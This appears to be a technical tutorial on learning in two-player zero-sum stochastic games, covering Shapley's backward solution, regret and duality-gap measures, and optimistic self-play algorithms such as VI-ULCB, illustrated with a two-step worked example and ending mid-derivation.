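# Learning in stochastic zero-sum games: one learner against an arbitrary opponent, and two learners seeking equilibrium

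## The game, its value and its equilibrium

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, models competition over several steps. At each step the game is in some state and every player chooses an action. The state and actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. Go is an example, with the board as the state and a single payoff at the end that depends on who won. Matrix games, such as rock-paper-scissors, are stochastic games with one state and one step. A stochastic game in which the opponent has only one action is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker whose actions change its surroundings.

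The players do not know the probabilities that move the game from state to state, and must learn by playing. A learning algorithm may control both players and search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Or it may control only one player, the learner, and try to earn enough over many plays against an opponent who may do anything. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, call the first setting offline and the second online. Many papers call control of both players "self-play".

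### The rules of play

An episode is one complete play of the game and has $H$ steps. At step $h$ both players see the current state $s$. The learner then picks one of $A$ actions, $a$, and the opponent simultaneously picks one of $B$ actions, $b$, so neither sees the other's choice first. The learner receives a payoff $r_h(s,a,b)$ between 0 and 1, the opponent loses the same amount, and the next state is drawn from the transition probabilities $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$. The learner's total payoff in an episode is therefore between 0 and $H$. After step $H$ the game restarts. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, use $S$ for the number of states possible at any one step. A count over all steps can be up to $H$ times larger.

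The following two-step game has all of these parts and is small enough to solve by hand. At step 1, each player picks 1 or 2, and the reward is 0. Equal picks lead to state X, and different picks lead to state Y. At step 2, the learner receives a reward of 1 in X if the picks match, and in Y only if both players pick 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. Here $H=A=B=2$, with at most two states per step and three in total.

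A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy uses only the current state and step. A general policy may use the whole history, and Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, also allow it a random number that the player can reuse at every step. In the example, a general policy can treat X differently depending on whether two 1s or two 2s led there, which a Markov policy cannot do.

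Two quantities measure how a pair of policies performs. Write $\mu$ for the learner's policy and $\nu$ for the opponent's. The V-value $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the learner's expected payoff from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$. The Q-value $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same expectation when the players first take actions $a$ and $b$ and only then follow their policies. For Markov policies each determines the other:

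$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s'),\qquad V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b),$$

with $V_{H+1}=0$, because nothing follows the last step.

### A single matrix game

State X on its own is the game of matching pennies. If the learner always picks 1, an opponent who knows this picks 2, and the learner gets nothing. The learner can do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If the learner picks 1 with probability $p$, it earns $p$ on average when the opponent picks 1 and $1-p$ when the opponent picks 2. The worst case is the smaller of the two, which is largest at $p=1/2$, so the learner can guarantee 1/2 on average against any opponent. The opponent can hold the learner to exactly 1/2 on average by also mixing evenly.

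That the two guarantees meet is no accident of this game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that for every payoff matrix $G$,

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\;x^{\top}Gy=\min_{y}\max_{x}\;x^{\top}Gy,$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over the mixed strategies of the two players. The common number is the value of the matrix game. On the left the learner commits to a mixture and the opponent replies; on the right the opponent commits. Revealing one's probabilities therefore costs nothing. Revealing one's actual action does, and the equation fails if the players must use single actions. In the version of matching pennies that Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, uses, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a player confined to single actions gets −1 when moving first and 1 when moving second.

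### Solving the game from the last step backwards

With several steps, a player must weigh the immediate payoff against the state to which the picks lead. Shapley's idea was to fold the future into a single matrix: add to each immediate payoff the value of the state that comes next, and solve the resulting matrix game. At the last step there is no future and the matrix holds only payoffs. Once each last-step state has its value, the matrices one step earlier are complete, and so on back to the start:

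$$Q_h^{\star}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\star}(s'),\qquad V_h^{\star}(s)=\max_{x}\min_{y}\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\,Q_h^{\star}(s,a,b).$$

In the example, we calculate the values at step 2 first. State X is matching pennies, which has value 1/2. State Y has value 0, because the opponent can pick 2 and leave the learner with no reward whatever the learner does. Step 1 gives no reward, so each entry of its matrix is the value of the state that the players' picks lead to.

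| State | Both pick 1 | Learner 1, opponent 2 | Learner 2, opponent 1 | Both pick 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (step 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y (step 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start (step 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The start is again matching pennies, with a prize of 1/2 instead of 1, so the value of the start is 1/4. In equilibrium, both players mix evenly at the start and at X. At Y, the opponent picks 2 and the learner may play anything.

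The value of the game is 1/4, the highest expected payoff that the learner can secure against every opponent. Backward solution finds the value of any game of this kind, which can be shown by induction. Suppose that from step $h+1$ onwards the learner can secure an expected payoff of $V_{h+1}^{\star}(s')$ from each state $s'$. At step $h$ the learner plays the best mixture for the matrix $Q_h^{\star}(s,\cdot,\cdot)$. Whatever the opponent picks, the payoff at that step plus the amount secured later is then at least $V_h^{\star}(s)$ on average. The opponent can likewise keep the learner from earning more than this on average, because the minimax theorem, applied at that one state, makes the two guarantees equal. The assumption is trivially true after the last step, so the result holds at every step back to the first. It also holds when the opponent uses a general policy, because the learner's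 mixture protects against each action regardless of the history that led to it.

We cannot avoid the recursion by applying von Neumann's theorem directly to the entire game. Bai and colleagues point out that the expected payoff is not linear in each player's policy. In the example, the chance that the learner wins at X contains the product of its probabilities of picking 1 at the start and at X, and both belong to the same policy. Even so, as Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) set out in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, the order of maximum and minimum does not matter for the whole game either, all Nash equilibria share one value, and at least one equilibrium consists of Markov policies.

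A best response to a policy is a policy that does best against it, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\mu^{\star},\nu^{\star})$ in which each is a best response to the other. Suppose the opponent in the example picks 1 at the start with probability 3/4 and follows the equilibrium policy after that. The learner earns $3/4\times1/2=3/8$ by picking 1 at the start and only 1/8 by picking 2. So the best response picks 1, and the opponent's deviation from equilibrium raises the learner's payoff from 1/4 to 3/8. Finding a best response to a fixed Markov policy is a one-player problem, because the opponent's action probabilities can be averaged into the transitions and payoffs. Against a general policy, the best response may need to depend on the history, which can help predict the opponent's next move better than the current state alone.

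An equilibrium policy guarantees the learner at least the value of the game on average, but equilibrium policies can differ in how much more they earn against a given opponent. Against an opponent who always picks 1, a learner who mixes evenly at the start and at X and picks 1 at Y earns 3/4 on average. A learner who follows the same policy but picks 2 at Y earns 1/4. Both policies belong to equilibria. The best response to this opponent is to always pick 1, which earns 1.

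Shapley's own game has no fixed length. It stops with some positive probability after every step, and the players' policies depend only on the state. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, works through the proof, which starts with any guess at the value of each state, builds the matrices from it, solves them, and uses the results as the next guess. If the chance of stopping is at least $q$ at each step, every round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $1-q$, so the guesses converge to one solution. Cutting the game off after $t$ steps changes its value by at most $(1-q)^tM/q$, where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. With $q=0.1$ and $M=1$, a hundred steps bring the error below 0.0003. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, present the version in which payoffs are discounted by a constant factor at each step,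 and the same argument applies. They add that the method has no counterpart when the game is not zero-sum, because the equilibrium value then need not be unique.

### Moving together and moving in turn

In chess and Go, only one player acts at a time. Bai and Jin fit such turn-based games into the same definition by giving the waiting player a single dummy action. Each matrix then has only one row or one column, so solving it means taking the largest or smallest entry. A turn-based game therefore always has an equilibrium in which both policies are deterministic.

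The value of a game can depend heavily on whether one player sees the other's action before choosing. Matching pennies, where the learner receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, is worth 1/2 when the players move simultaneously. If the learner moves first and the next state records the pick, the opponent sees it and picks the other side, which makes both possible next states, and therefore the game, worth 0. If the opponent moves first, the learner copies the pick and the game is worth 1. The simultaneous value always lies between the values of the two turn-based versions, and can equal either, which is why results for turn-based games do not carry over directly to simultaneous games.

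### Learning by playing

All the calculations so far require the transition probabilities. A player who doesn't know them has to estimate, for every state, step and pair of actions, how likely each next state is. Payoffs may be unknown too, but Liu and colleagues treat them as known because the transitions are harder to learn.

A single player can learn what an action does in any state it can reach by trying it. In a game, the outcome depends on both players' actions, and the learner chooses only its own. If the opponent in the two-step example picks 1 at the start for a thousand episodes, the learner sees that (1,1) leads to X and (2,1) to Y, but gets no evidence about what follows when the opponent picks 2, which it could do in the next episode. Wei and colleagues, who study a game without restarts, identify a worse danger, that the opponent may trap the learner in a bad state before the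 learner knows to avoid it. They rule this out by assuming that the learner can always reach every state in a bounded average time, whatever the opponent does. In the episodic game, restarts prevent permanent traps, but the learner may still lack data on actions the opponent has not played. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that if the learner does not see the opponent's actions, even infinitely many episodes cannot reveal the transition probabilities.

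An algorithm that controls both players can choose both halves of the pair, but the way such algorithms explore creates a different difficulty. Most of them are optimistic, meaning that they act on the most favourable estimates the data still allow. An untried action pair starts with the highest value possible over the remaining steps. Each visit replaces part of this initial estimate with observed results plus a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. In the algorithms of Bai and colleagues, the bonus is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits. The estimates then stay above the true values with high probability. If a single learner who sees the opponent's actions earns about as much as the estimates predicted, the earnings are at least about the value of the game. If the learner keeps earning less, some action pair had too high an estimate, and the new visits lower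 it, so each pair can fall short of its estimate only a limited number of times.

When the algorithm controls both players, "most favourable" means highest for the learner and lowest for the opponent, so the algorithm keeps two estimates of every Q-value. Bai and Jin explain that each player cannot just act greedily on its own estimate, because each player's best action depends on what the other is about to do. The two policies must therefore be computed jointly.

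The guarantees for such algorithms are usually bounds on regret, the learner's accumulated shortfall against some benchmark, or on the number of episodes an algorithm needs to come close to equilibrium. Papers write them with the symbol Õ, an upper bound on growth that leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For example, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove bounds that grow with the square root of the number of steps played in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*. If the bound on total shortfall over $K$ episodes is Õ(√K), playing a hundred times as many episodes raises it roughly tenfold, so the bound per episode falls to about a tenth. Õ is a good guide to how a method scales, but the omitted constants can be large enough to make it a poor guide to performance over a few hundred episodes.

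## Choosing the measure of success

In the two-step game, a learner who always picks 1 wins every episode against an opponent who always picks 1. Against another opponent, the same learner could win nothing. This learner gets the best possible score under some measures and the worst under others, so a bound means little unless we know which measure it uses and whether that measure suits the task.

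### Control, visibility and purpose

The choice of measure depends mostly on whether the algorithm controls both players or only one. Wei and colleagues used a different measure for each setting. Offline, where the algorithm controls both players, they counted the steps at which the worst-case payoff of the learner's policy was more than a chosen error below the best achievable, and ignored what the players earned in the meantime. Online, where it controls only one, they added up how far the learner's payoffs fell short of the value of the game. They noted that earlier online work had used two benchmarks: the payoff when both players play optimally, and the payoff of the learner's best stationary reply to the opponent, which depends only on the current state. These benchmarks now define Nash-value regret and external regret, respectively. Tian and colleagues add that the offline setting suits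 training in a simulator, while the online setting suits a player that keeps learning throughout its life.

Whether the learner can see the opponent's moves matters only when it doesn't control the opponent, because an algorithm that chooses both moves sees both. Researchers call a game "informed" if the opponent's moves are visible and "unknown" or "uninformed" if they are hidden. These words describe only what the learner observes during play, not how much it knows about the game beforehand. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of hidden moves: wireless transmitters that share a channel and decide simultaneously, each without knowing what the others are doing.

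The remaining question is whether the purpose is to find a good policy to keep or to earn payoff while learning. The answer usually follows from who controls the players. A Go program that trains by playing itself controls both players, and the games it loses in training don't matter. But if every training episode were a costly physical experiment, even an algorithm that controls both players would have reason to keep its policies good throughout.

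### Distance from equilibrium

Write $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the learner's expected payoff over a whole episode from a fixed starting state, and $V^{\star}$ for the value of the game. A dagger marks a best response, so $V^{\dagger,\nu}=\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}$ is the most that anyone can earn against $\nu$, and $V^{\mu,\dagger}=\min_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'}$ is the least that $\mu$ can earn against anyone. The duality gap of a pair of policies is

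$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu)=V^{\dagger,\nu}-V^{\mu,\dagger}.$$

Since the learner can secure $V^{\star}$ and the opponent can hold it to $V^{\star}$, we have $V^{\mu,\dagger}\le V^{\star}\le V^{\dagger,\nu}$. The gap is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. We can split it in two ways:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu)=\underbrace{(V^{\dagger,\nu}-V^{\star})+(V^{\star}-V^{\mu,\dagger})}_{\text{measured from the value of the game}}=\underbrace{(V^{\dagger,\nu}-V^{\mu,\nu})+(V^{\mu,\nu}-V^{\mu,\dagger})}_{\text{measured from the current payoff}}.$$

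Suppose both players always pick 1. The payoff is 1, and the value of the game is 1/4. The learner cannot gain by switching, but an opponent who knows the learner's policy can reduce the payoff to 0 by picking 2 at the second step, so the gap is 1. If we split the gap at the value, the opponent's policy accounts for 3/4 of it and the learner's for 1/4. If we split it at the current payoff, the whole gap is the opponent's possible gain from switching.

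In the split around the current payoff, each term is the most one player can gain by changing policy alone. Both terms are non-negative, so if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε this way, and the pair is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if neither player can gain more than ε, the gap is at most 2ε. The split around the value shows how much each policy contributes to the gap, which matters to someone who will keep only one of them.

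Terminology varies between papers. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the gap "NashConv" and uses "exploitability" to mean a policy's worst-case return. Xie and colleagues use "exploitability" for the amount one player would lose if the other switched to a best response.

An algorithm that plays $K$ episodes produces a pair $(\mu^k,\nu^k)$ in each. Bai and Jin add up the gaps:

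$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\dagger,\nu^k}-V^{\mu^k,\dagger}\right).$$

They call this sum "regret", although it measures each policy's losses against an imagined best response, a new one in every episode, rather than against a real opponent. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) also uses "regret", but only for the learner's part, the sum of $V^{\star}-V^{\mu^k,\dagger}$. Readers should check the formula behind a self-play paper's regret bound before comparing it with an online result.

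An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of steps, after which it returns a pair of policies with a gap of at most ε, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$. It depends only on the gap of the returned pair, not on a sum over episodes.

### Payoff against a real opponent

With an opponent outside the learner's control, $\nu^k$ is whatever that opponent plays in episode $k$. Three measures subtract the learner's actual expected earnings from three different benchmarks. Nash-value regret uses the value of the game:

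$$\mathrm{NR}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\star}-V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right).$$

It can be negative, since a weak opponent may let the learner earn more than the value. External regret uses the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

$$\mathrm{ER}(K)=\max_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\mu,\nu^k}-V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right).$$

The maximum is over a set of policies that Liu and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on adversarial opponents, call the baseline class. It may contain only Markov policies or all general policies. In their motivating example, the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the rest. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move with equal probability, averages zero, so its Nash-value regret is low. Always playing paper would win the first half and draw the second, so the equilibrium policy's external regret grows in proportion to $K$.

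External regret holds the opponent's policies fixed when comparing the learner with alternatives, although an opponent who reacts would have played differently against a different learner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret, which accounts for that reaction, to stochastic games. Pure-strategy maximin regret uses a lower benchmark, the value the learner can guarantee without randomizing its actions.

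Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, introduced a benchmark between the value of the game and the best fixed policy. They assume that the opponent commits to a Markov policy at the start of each episode. They then solve the game backwards as usual, except that at each state the opponent may use only the action probabilities that it actually used there in one of the $K$ episodes:

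$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)=\max_{x}\min_{k\le K}\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,\nu_h^k(b\mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s')\Big].$$

The result at the starting state, $V^{\mathrm{emp}}$, is the empirical Nash value. Empirical Nash-value regret is

$$\mathrm{ENR}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\mathrm{emp}}-V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right).$$

The restriction applies separately at each state, so the imagined opponent can combine its first step from one episode with its second step from another. This makes the benchmark lower than the one used for external regret.

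A learner cannot compute any of these regrets from its own payoffs, because it knows neither the value of the game nor what another policy would have earned. The regrets are used to analyze algorithms, and they are well defined even when the learner cannot see the opponent's moves.

### How the measures are ordered

For an opponent who plays Markov policies, and a baseline class that includes all Markov policies,

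$$\mathrm{NR}(K)\le\mathrm{ENR}(K)\le\mathrm{ER}(K)\le\mathrm{Gap}(K).$$

The three regrets subtract the same earnings, so for the first two inequalities we only need to compare benchmarks.

The empirical value of the game is at least its ordinary value, which follows by backward induction. After the last step both are zero. If the empirical value is at least the ordinary value at every state of step $h+1$, then every entry of the matrix at step $h$ is at least as large in the empirical calculation as in the ordinary one. The opponent also has fewer mixtures to choose from in the empirical calculation, which can only raise the minimum. So the inequality also holds at step $h$, and by induction at the start of the game.

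For the second inequality, let $\hat\mu$ be the policy that plays the maximising mixture $x$ from the empirical calculation at every state. Suppose that from step $h+1$ onwards $\hat\mu$ earns at least the empirical value against each policy $\nu^k$ that the opponent used. At step $h$, the mixture protects against each $\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$, so $\hat\mu$ also earns at least $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$ from that step. By backward induction, $\hat\mu$ earns at least $V^{\mathrm{emp}}$ in every episode. Since $\hat\mu$ is a fixed policy, the best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much in total.

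The last inequality holds because a best response chosen separately for each episode does at least as well as the best single policy, so the external benchmark is at most the sum of the $V^{\dagger,\nu^k}$. The learner's actual payoff $V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}$ is also at least its worst case $V^{\mu^k,\dagger}$. Replacing both terms therefore cannot decrease the difference, and it gives the total duality gap.

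If the opponent never changes its policy, the minimum in the empirical calculation is over that policy alone, so the calculation finds the best response to it, and empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret. At the other extreme, if the opponent's policies include playing each action with certainty at every state, the empirical value equals the value of the game, because a minimum over mixtures is always reached at a single action.

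All the benchmarks can differ at once. Suppose that in the two-step game the opponent always picks 1 in half of the episodes, and picks 1 with probability 3/4 at every state in the other half. The value of the game is still 1/4. In the empirical calculation the learner always picks 1, the worst available opponent matches it with probability 3/4 at the second step, and the value is 3/4. The best fixed policy also always picks 1, but it earns 1 in one half of the episodes and 3/4 in the other, an average of 7/8.

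### The two-step game under each measure

The table compares two learners. The "even" learner plays an equilibrium policy, mixing evenly at the start and at X and picking 1 at Y. The other always picks 1. All figures are averages per episode. In the last two rows, the opponent always picks 1 in the first half of the episodes and 2 in the second half.

| Opponent | Learner | Earned | Nash-value regret | Empirical Nash-value regret | External regret | Duality gap |
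|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | Even | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | Even | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 1 | −3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1, then always 2 | Even | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Always 1, then always 2 | Always 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The learner who always picks 1 has no external regret against an opponent who also always picks 1, but it belongs to the pair with the larger duality gap because its worst case is 0.

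Against the switching opponent, the empirical benchmark is lower than what a fixed policy can achieve. A policy that picks 2 at the start, 1 at Y and 2 at X wins every episode. While the opponent always picks 1, the start leads to Y, where picking 1 wins. Once the opponent always picks 2, the start leads to X, where picking 2 wins. The policy works because the state reached after the first step reveals which phase the opponent is in. In the empirical calculation, the imagined opponent can defeat this policy by picking 1 at the start, as in the early episodes, and then 2 at Y, as in the late ones. Since both single actions are available to it at every state, the benchmark falls from 1 to 1/4.

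Tian and colleagues chose Nash-value regret, although external regret's benchmark of 1 may seem fairer because the opponent never played that spoiling combination. They did so after proving that, when the learner cannot see the opponent's moves, achieving low external regret can take a number of episodes exponential in $H$. This obstacle does not arise in self-play, because the algorithm's designer determines both policies and need not guard against a hostile choice of $\nu^k$.

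### What each guarantee is worth

If a learner's policy satisfies $V^{\star}-V^{\mu,\dagger}\le\varepsilon$, it earns at least $V^{\star}-\varepsilon$ on average against any opponent, including one who knows the policy and uses the whole history. A user can therefore train the policy, freeze it and deploy it. With ε = 0.01, its expected Nash-value regret over 1,000 later episodes is at most 10 against any opponent. But this guarantee does not help the learner exploit a weak opponent. If the opponent always picks 1, the even learner keeps earning 1/4 less per episode than the best response would.

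A low Nash-value regret in one run is weaker evidence, because the opponent may never exploit the learner's weakness. Suppose the learner who always picks 1 plays 1,000 episodes against an opponent who always picks 1. Its Nash-value regret is −750. If the opponent then switches to always picking 2, the learner earns nothing and its regret rises by 1/4 per episode, so it takes 3,000 more episodes to return to zero.

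An algorithm with a proved bound against every opponent must eventually respond to the switch, but the proof assumes that the algorithm keeps learning, so it does not cover the policy held after episode 1,000 if that policy is then frozen.

The weakness of Nash-value regret is even clearer in self-play. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that the second player's regret, defined in this way, is the negative of the first player's. Small regret for both players therefore shows only that the average payoff is close to the value of the game. If both players use deterministic policies in the two-step game and the learner wins one episode in every four, both regrets are zero after every fourth episode. But every pair of policies has a gap of 1, the largest possible in this game, because a deterministic learner's worst case is 0 and the best response to a deterministic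 opponent earns 1. Bai and Jin explain that, for the same reason, they cannot build a self-play guarantee from R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), whose bound is relative to the equilibrium payoff.

### Making the opponent test the learner

The difficulty disappears if the opponent always plays a best response to the learner's current policy. Then $V^{\mu^k,\nu^k}=V^{\mu^k,\dagger}$, and Nash-value regret becomes

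$$\mathrm{NR}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\star}-V^{\mu^k,\dagger}\right).$$

Every term is now nonnegative, so a lucky episode cannot offset the loss from a bad policy. If a one-player algorithm guarantees that the total is at most $c\sqrt K$ against any opponent, the average shortfall is at most $c/\sqrt K$, and at least one of the learner's policies has a worst-case payoff within $c/\sqrt K$ of the best possible. Xie and colleagues mention this opponent as a special case of their online setting.

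An algorithm that controls the opponent can try to supply such a best response, but it does not know the transition probabilities and so cannot compute one exactly. Wei and colleagues use an optimistic substitute. The learner first picks the policy with the best worst case under the most favourable model that the data still allow. Given this policy, the opponent picks the reply and the plausible model that together leave the learner with the least. If the true model is among the plausible ones, then, apart from a small computational tolerance, the learner's estimate is at least the value of the game, and the opponent's estimate is at most the true worst case of the learner's policy. So

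$$V^{\star}-V^{\mu,\dagger}\;\le\;\text{learner's estimate}-\text{opponent's estimate}.$$

If the right-hand side is large, at least one of the two models must be inaccurate for the states and actions that arise when these two policies are played against each other. Playing them produces data on those states and actions, which brings the two estimates closer together. Once the estimates are close, the inequality guarantees that the learner's policy is near-optimal. Wei and colleagues work with average payoffs in a game without restarts, but the same argument applies to episodic games.

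*The Power of Exploiter* applies the idea to games with large state spaces. A main player follows an optimistic equilibrium policy while a second player, the exploiter, looks only for the main player's weaknesses. In both designs the players have unequal roles, and each run yields a good policy for only one of them. A second run with the roles exchanged yields a policy for the other player, and the two policies together form an approximate equilibrium. If each policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, the duality gap of the pair is at most 2ε.

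### From a total to a single pair of policies

A bound on the total duality gap easily yields an approximate equilibrium. If $\mathrm{Gap}(K)\le c\sqrt K$, then the pair of policies from one of the $K$ episodes, chosen uniformly at random, has expected gap $\mathrm{Gap}(K)/K\le c/\sqrt K$, which is at most ε once $K\ge c^2/\varepsilon^2$. Bai and Jin convert their bound this way for a game that always starts in the same state.

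A randomly chosen pair of policies can have a large gap. Xie and colleagues avoid this risk by using the upper and lower estimates of the payoff that the algorithm already computes in each episode. The difference between these estimates bounds that episode's gap up to a small error, so they keep the pair of policies with the smallest difference. The smallest difference cannot exceed the average, so the bound on the total again limits the gap of the chosen pair.

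The reverse conversion is less efficient. Suppose that an algorithm needs $c/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a pair with a gap of at most ε, and that its policies are poor until then. Each exploratory episode may contribute a gap of up to $H$, and each later one contributes at most ε, so

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)\le \frac{cH}{\varepsilon^2}+\varepsilon K.$$

With $\varepsilon=K^{-1/3}$, the right-hand side becomes $(cH+1)K^{2/3}$, which grows faster than $\sqrt K$. Bai and Jin's explore-first algorithm has this rate. Its sample complexity for finding an equilibrium has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as that of an algorithm with $\sqrt K$ total regret, so its larger regret is a disadvantage only if the payoffs during learning matter.

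### Why averaging works in matrix games

In a matrix game there is another route, which needs no bound on the gap of any pair that the players actually use. Let the players use mixtures $x_t$ and $y_t$ in rounds $t=1,\dots,T$ of a game with payoff matrix $G$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of their mixtures. The payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so the players' external regrets are

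$$R_1=T\max_{x}x^{\top}G\bar y-\sum_{t}x_t^{\top}Gy_t,\qquad R_2=\sum_{t}x_t^{\top}Gy_t-T\min_{y}\bar x^{\top}Gy.$$

When we add them, the payoffs actually earned cancel:

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_{x}x^{\top}G\bar y-\min_{y}\bar x^{\top}Gy.$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average mixtures. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) state this equality in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* and conclude from it that the sum of the regrets is never negative. If both players run algorithms whose external regret grows like $\sqrt T$, their average mixtures approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

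The policies played in individual rounds can stay far from equilibrium even when their averages form one. If the players in matching pennies cycle through the pairs (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,1), then after every full cycle each player's average is the even mixture, both regrets are zero, and the averages form an exact equilibrium. But each round's pair has a gap of 1. Last-iterate convergence is the separate question of whether the policies in use converge. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) studies this question for stochastic games.

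### Why the same averaging fails over several steps

The derivation relied on linearity, but the value of a stochastic game is not linear in the policy. Suppose that the opponent in the two-step game always picks 2, and the learner alternates between episodes of always picking 1 and episodes of always picking 2. Always picking 1 leads to Y and earns 0, while always picking 2 earns 1, so the learner averages 1/2. Averaging the two policies at each state gives a policy that picks 1 or 2 with equal probability everywhere. This policy reaches X half the time and wins there half the time, so it earns only 1/4. It earns less because the original policies always followed a 2 at the start with a 2 at X, and averaging state by state removes that correlation.

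One fix is to average whole policies. At the start of each episode, the player draws one of its past policies at random and follows it to the end. The expected payoff against any opponent is then the average of the payoffs of the policies in the draw, so linearity is restored and the derivation for matrix games works. The result is a general policy that reuses one random number at every step.

It also requires a stronger regret guarantee. An opponent who watches the early steps may work out which policy the player drew and respond to it, so the regret bounds must compare each player with all general policies. Bounds that cover only Markov policies guarantee the averages only against Markov opponents. Bai and Jin define the sum of the two external regrets as "weak regret" and show that it is at most the total duality gap. They also show that if an algorithm has low external regret against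 an arbitrary opponent, two copies of it playing each other have low weak regret.

Another approach runs a matrix-game learner separately at every state, with estimated future payoffs included in the matrix. The matrix then changes as the estimates for later steps change, so the equality no longer holds. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, the top row gives the learner 1 in the first round and the bottom row gives 1 in the second, and all other payoffs are 0. A learner who plays the top row and then the bottom row gets 2, while the best fixed row gets 1. The learner's regret is −1 and the opponent's is 0, so the sum is negative, which cannot happen with a fixed matrix. Yang and Ma (2022) prove in *$O(T^{-1})$ Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* that the sum is still approximately non-negative for the algorithm they analyse, in which the players update their value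 estimates smoothly.

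## Finding an equilibrium when both players are controlled

An algorithm that controls both players has to estimate each state's matrix from the episodes it plays, and choose moves for both players that improve the estimates where it matters. It can keep one joint table with $AB$ entries per state and step, one for each pair of actions, or a smaller table for each player that covers only that player's own actions. Proofs for the joint table reach the best possible dependence on $H$, and proofs for the separate tables reach the best possible dependence on $A$ and $B$, but no algorithm that learns by playing appears to achieve both. All the bounds below count episodes, and $S$ is the number of states possible at any one step.

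### Two estimates for every pair of actions

VI-ULCB, the algorithm of Bai and Jin, takes its name from value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds. It counts how often each pair of actions has occurred in each state and what state followed, and turns the counts into estimated transition probabilities $\widehat P_h$. Before every episode it works backwards from the last step and computes

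$$\overline Q_h=\min\{r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta,\;H\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta,\;0\},$$

where $\widehat P_h V$ is the average of $V$ over the estimated next states. The bonus $\beta$ after $t$ visits is proportional to $\sqrt{H^2S/t}$, apart from logarithms. A pair of actions that has never occurred keeps the widest possible estimates, $H$ and 0.

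The algorithm must then choose a policy for each player at each state, and set $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the expected upper and lower estimates under those policies. For $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ to bound the duality gap of the pair of policies about to be played, the upper estimate must be at least what a best response would earn against the opponent's chosen policy, and the lower estimate at most what the learner's chosen policy earns in its worst case. This is a stronger requirement than enclosing the value of the game.

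Separate choices by the two players can break this requirement. Take state X of the two-step game, where the learner wins if the picks match, and suppose that every pair of picks has occurred there many times except (2,2). If we ignore the small bonuses on the familiar pairs, the estimates are

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

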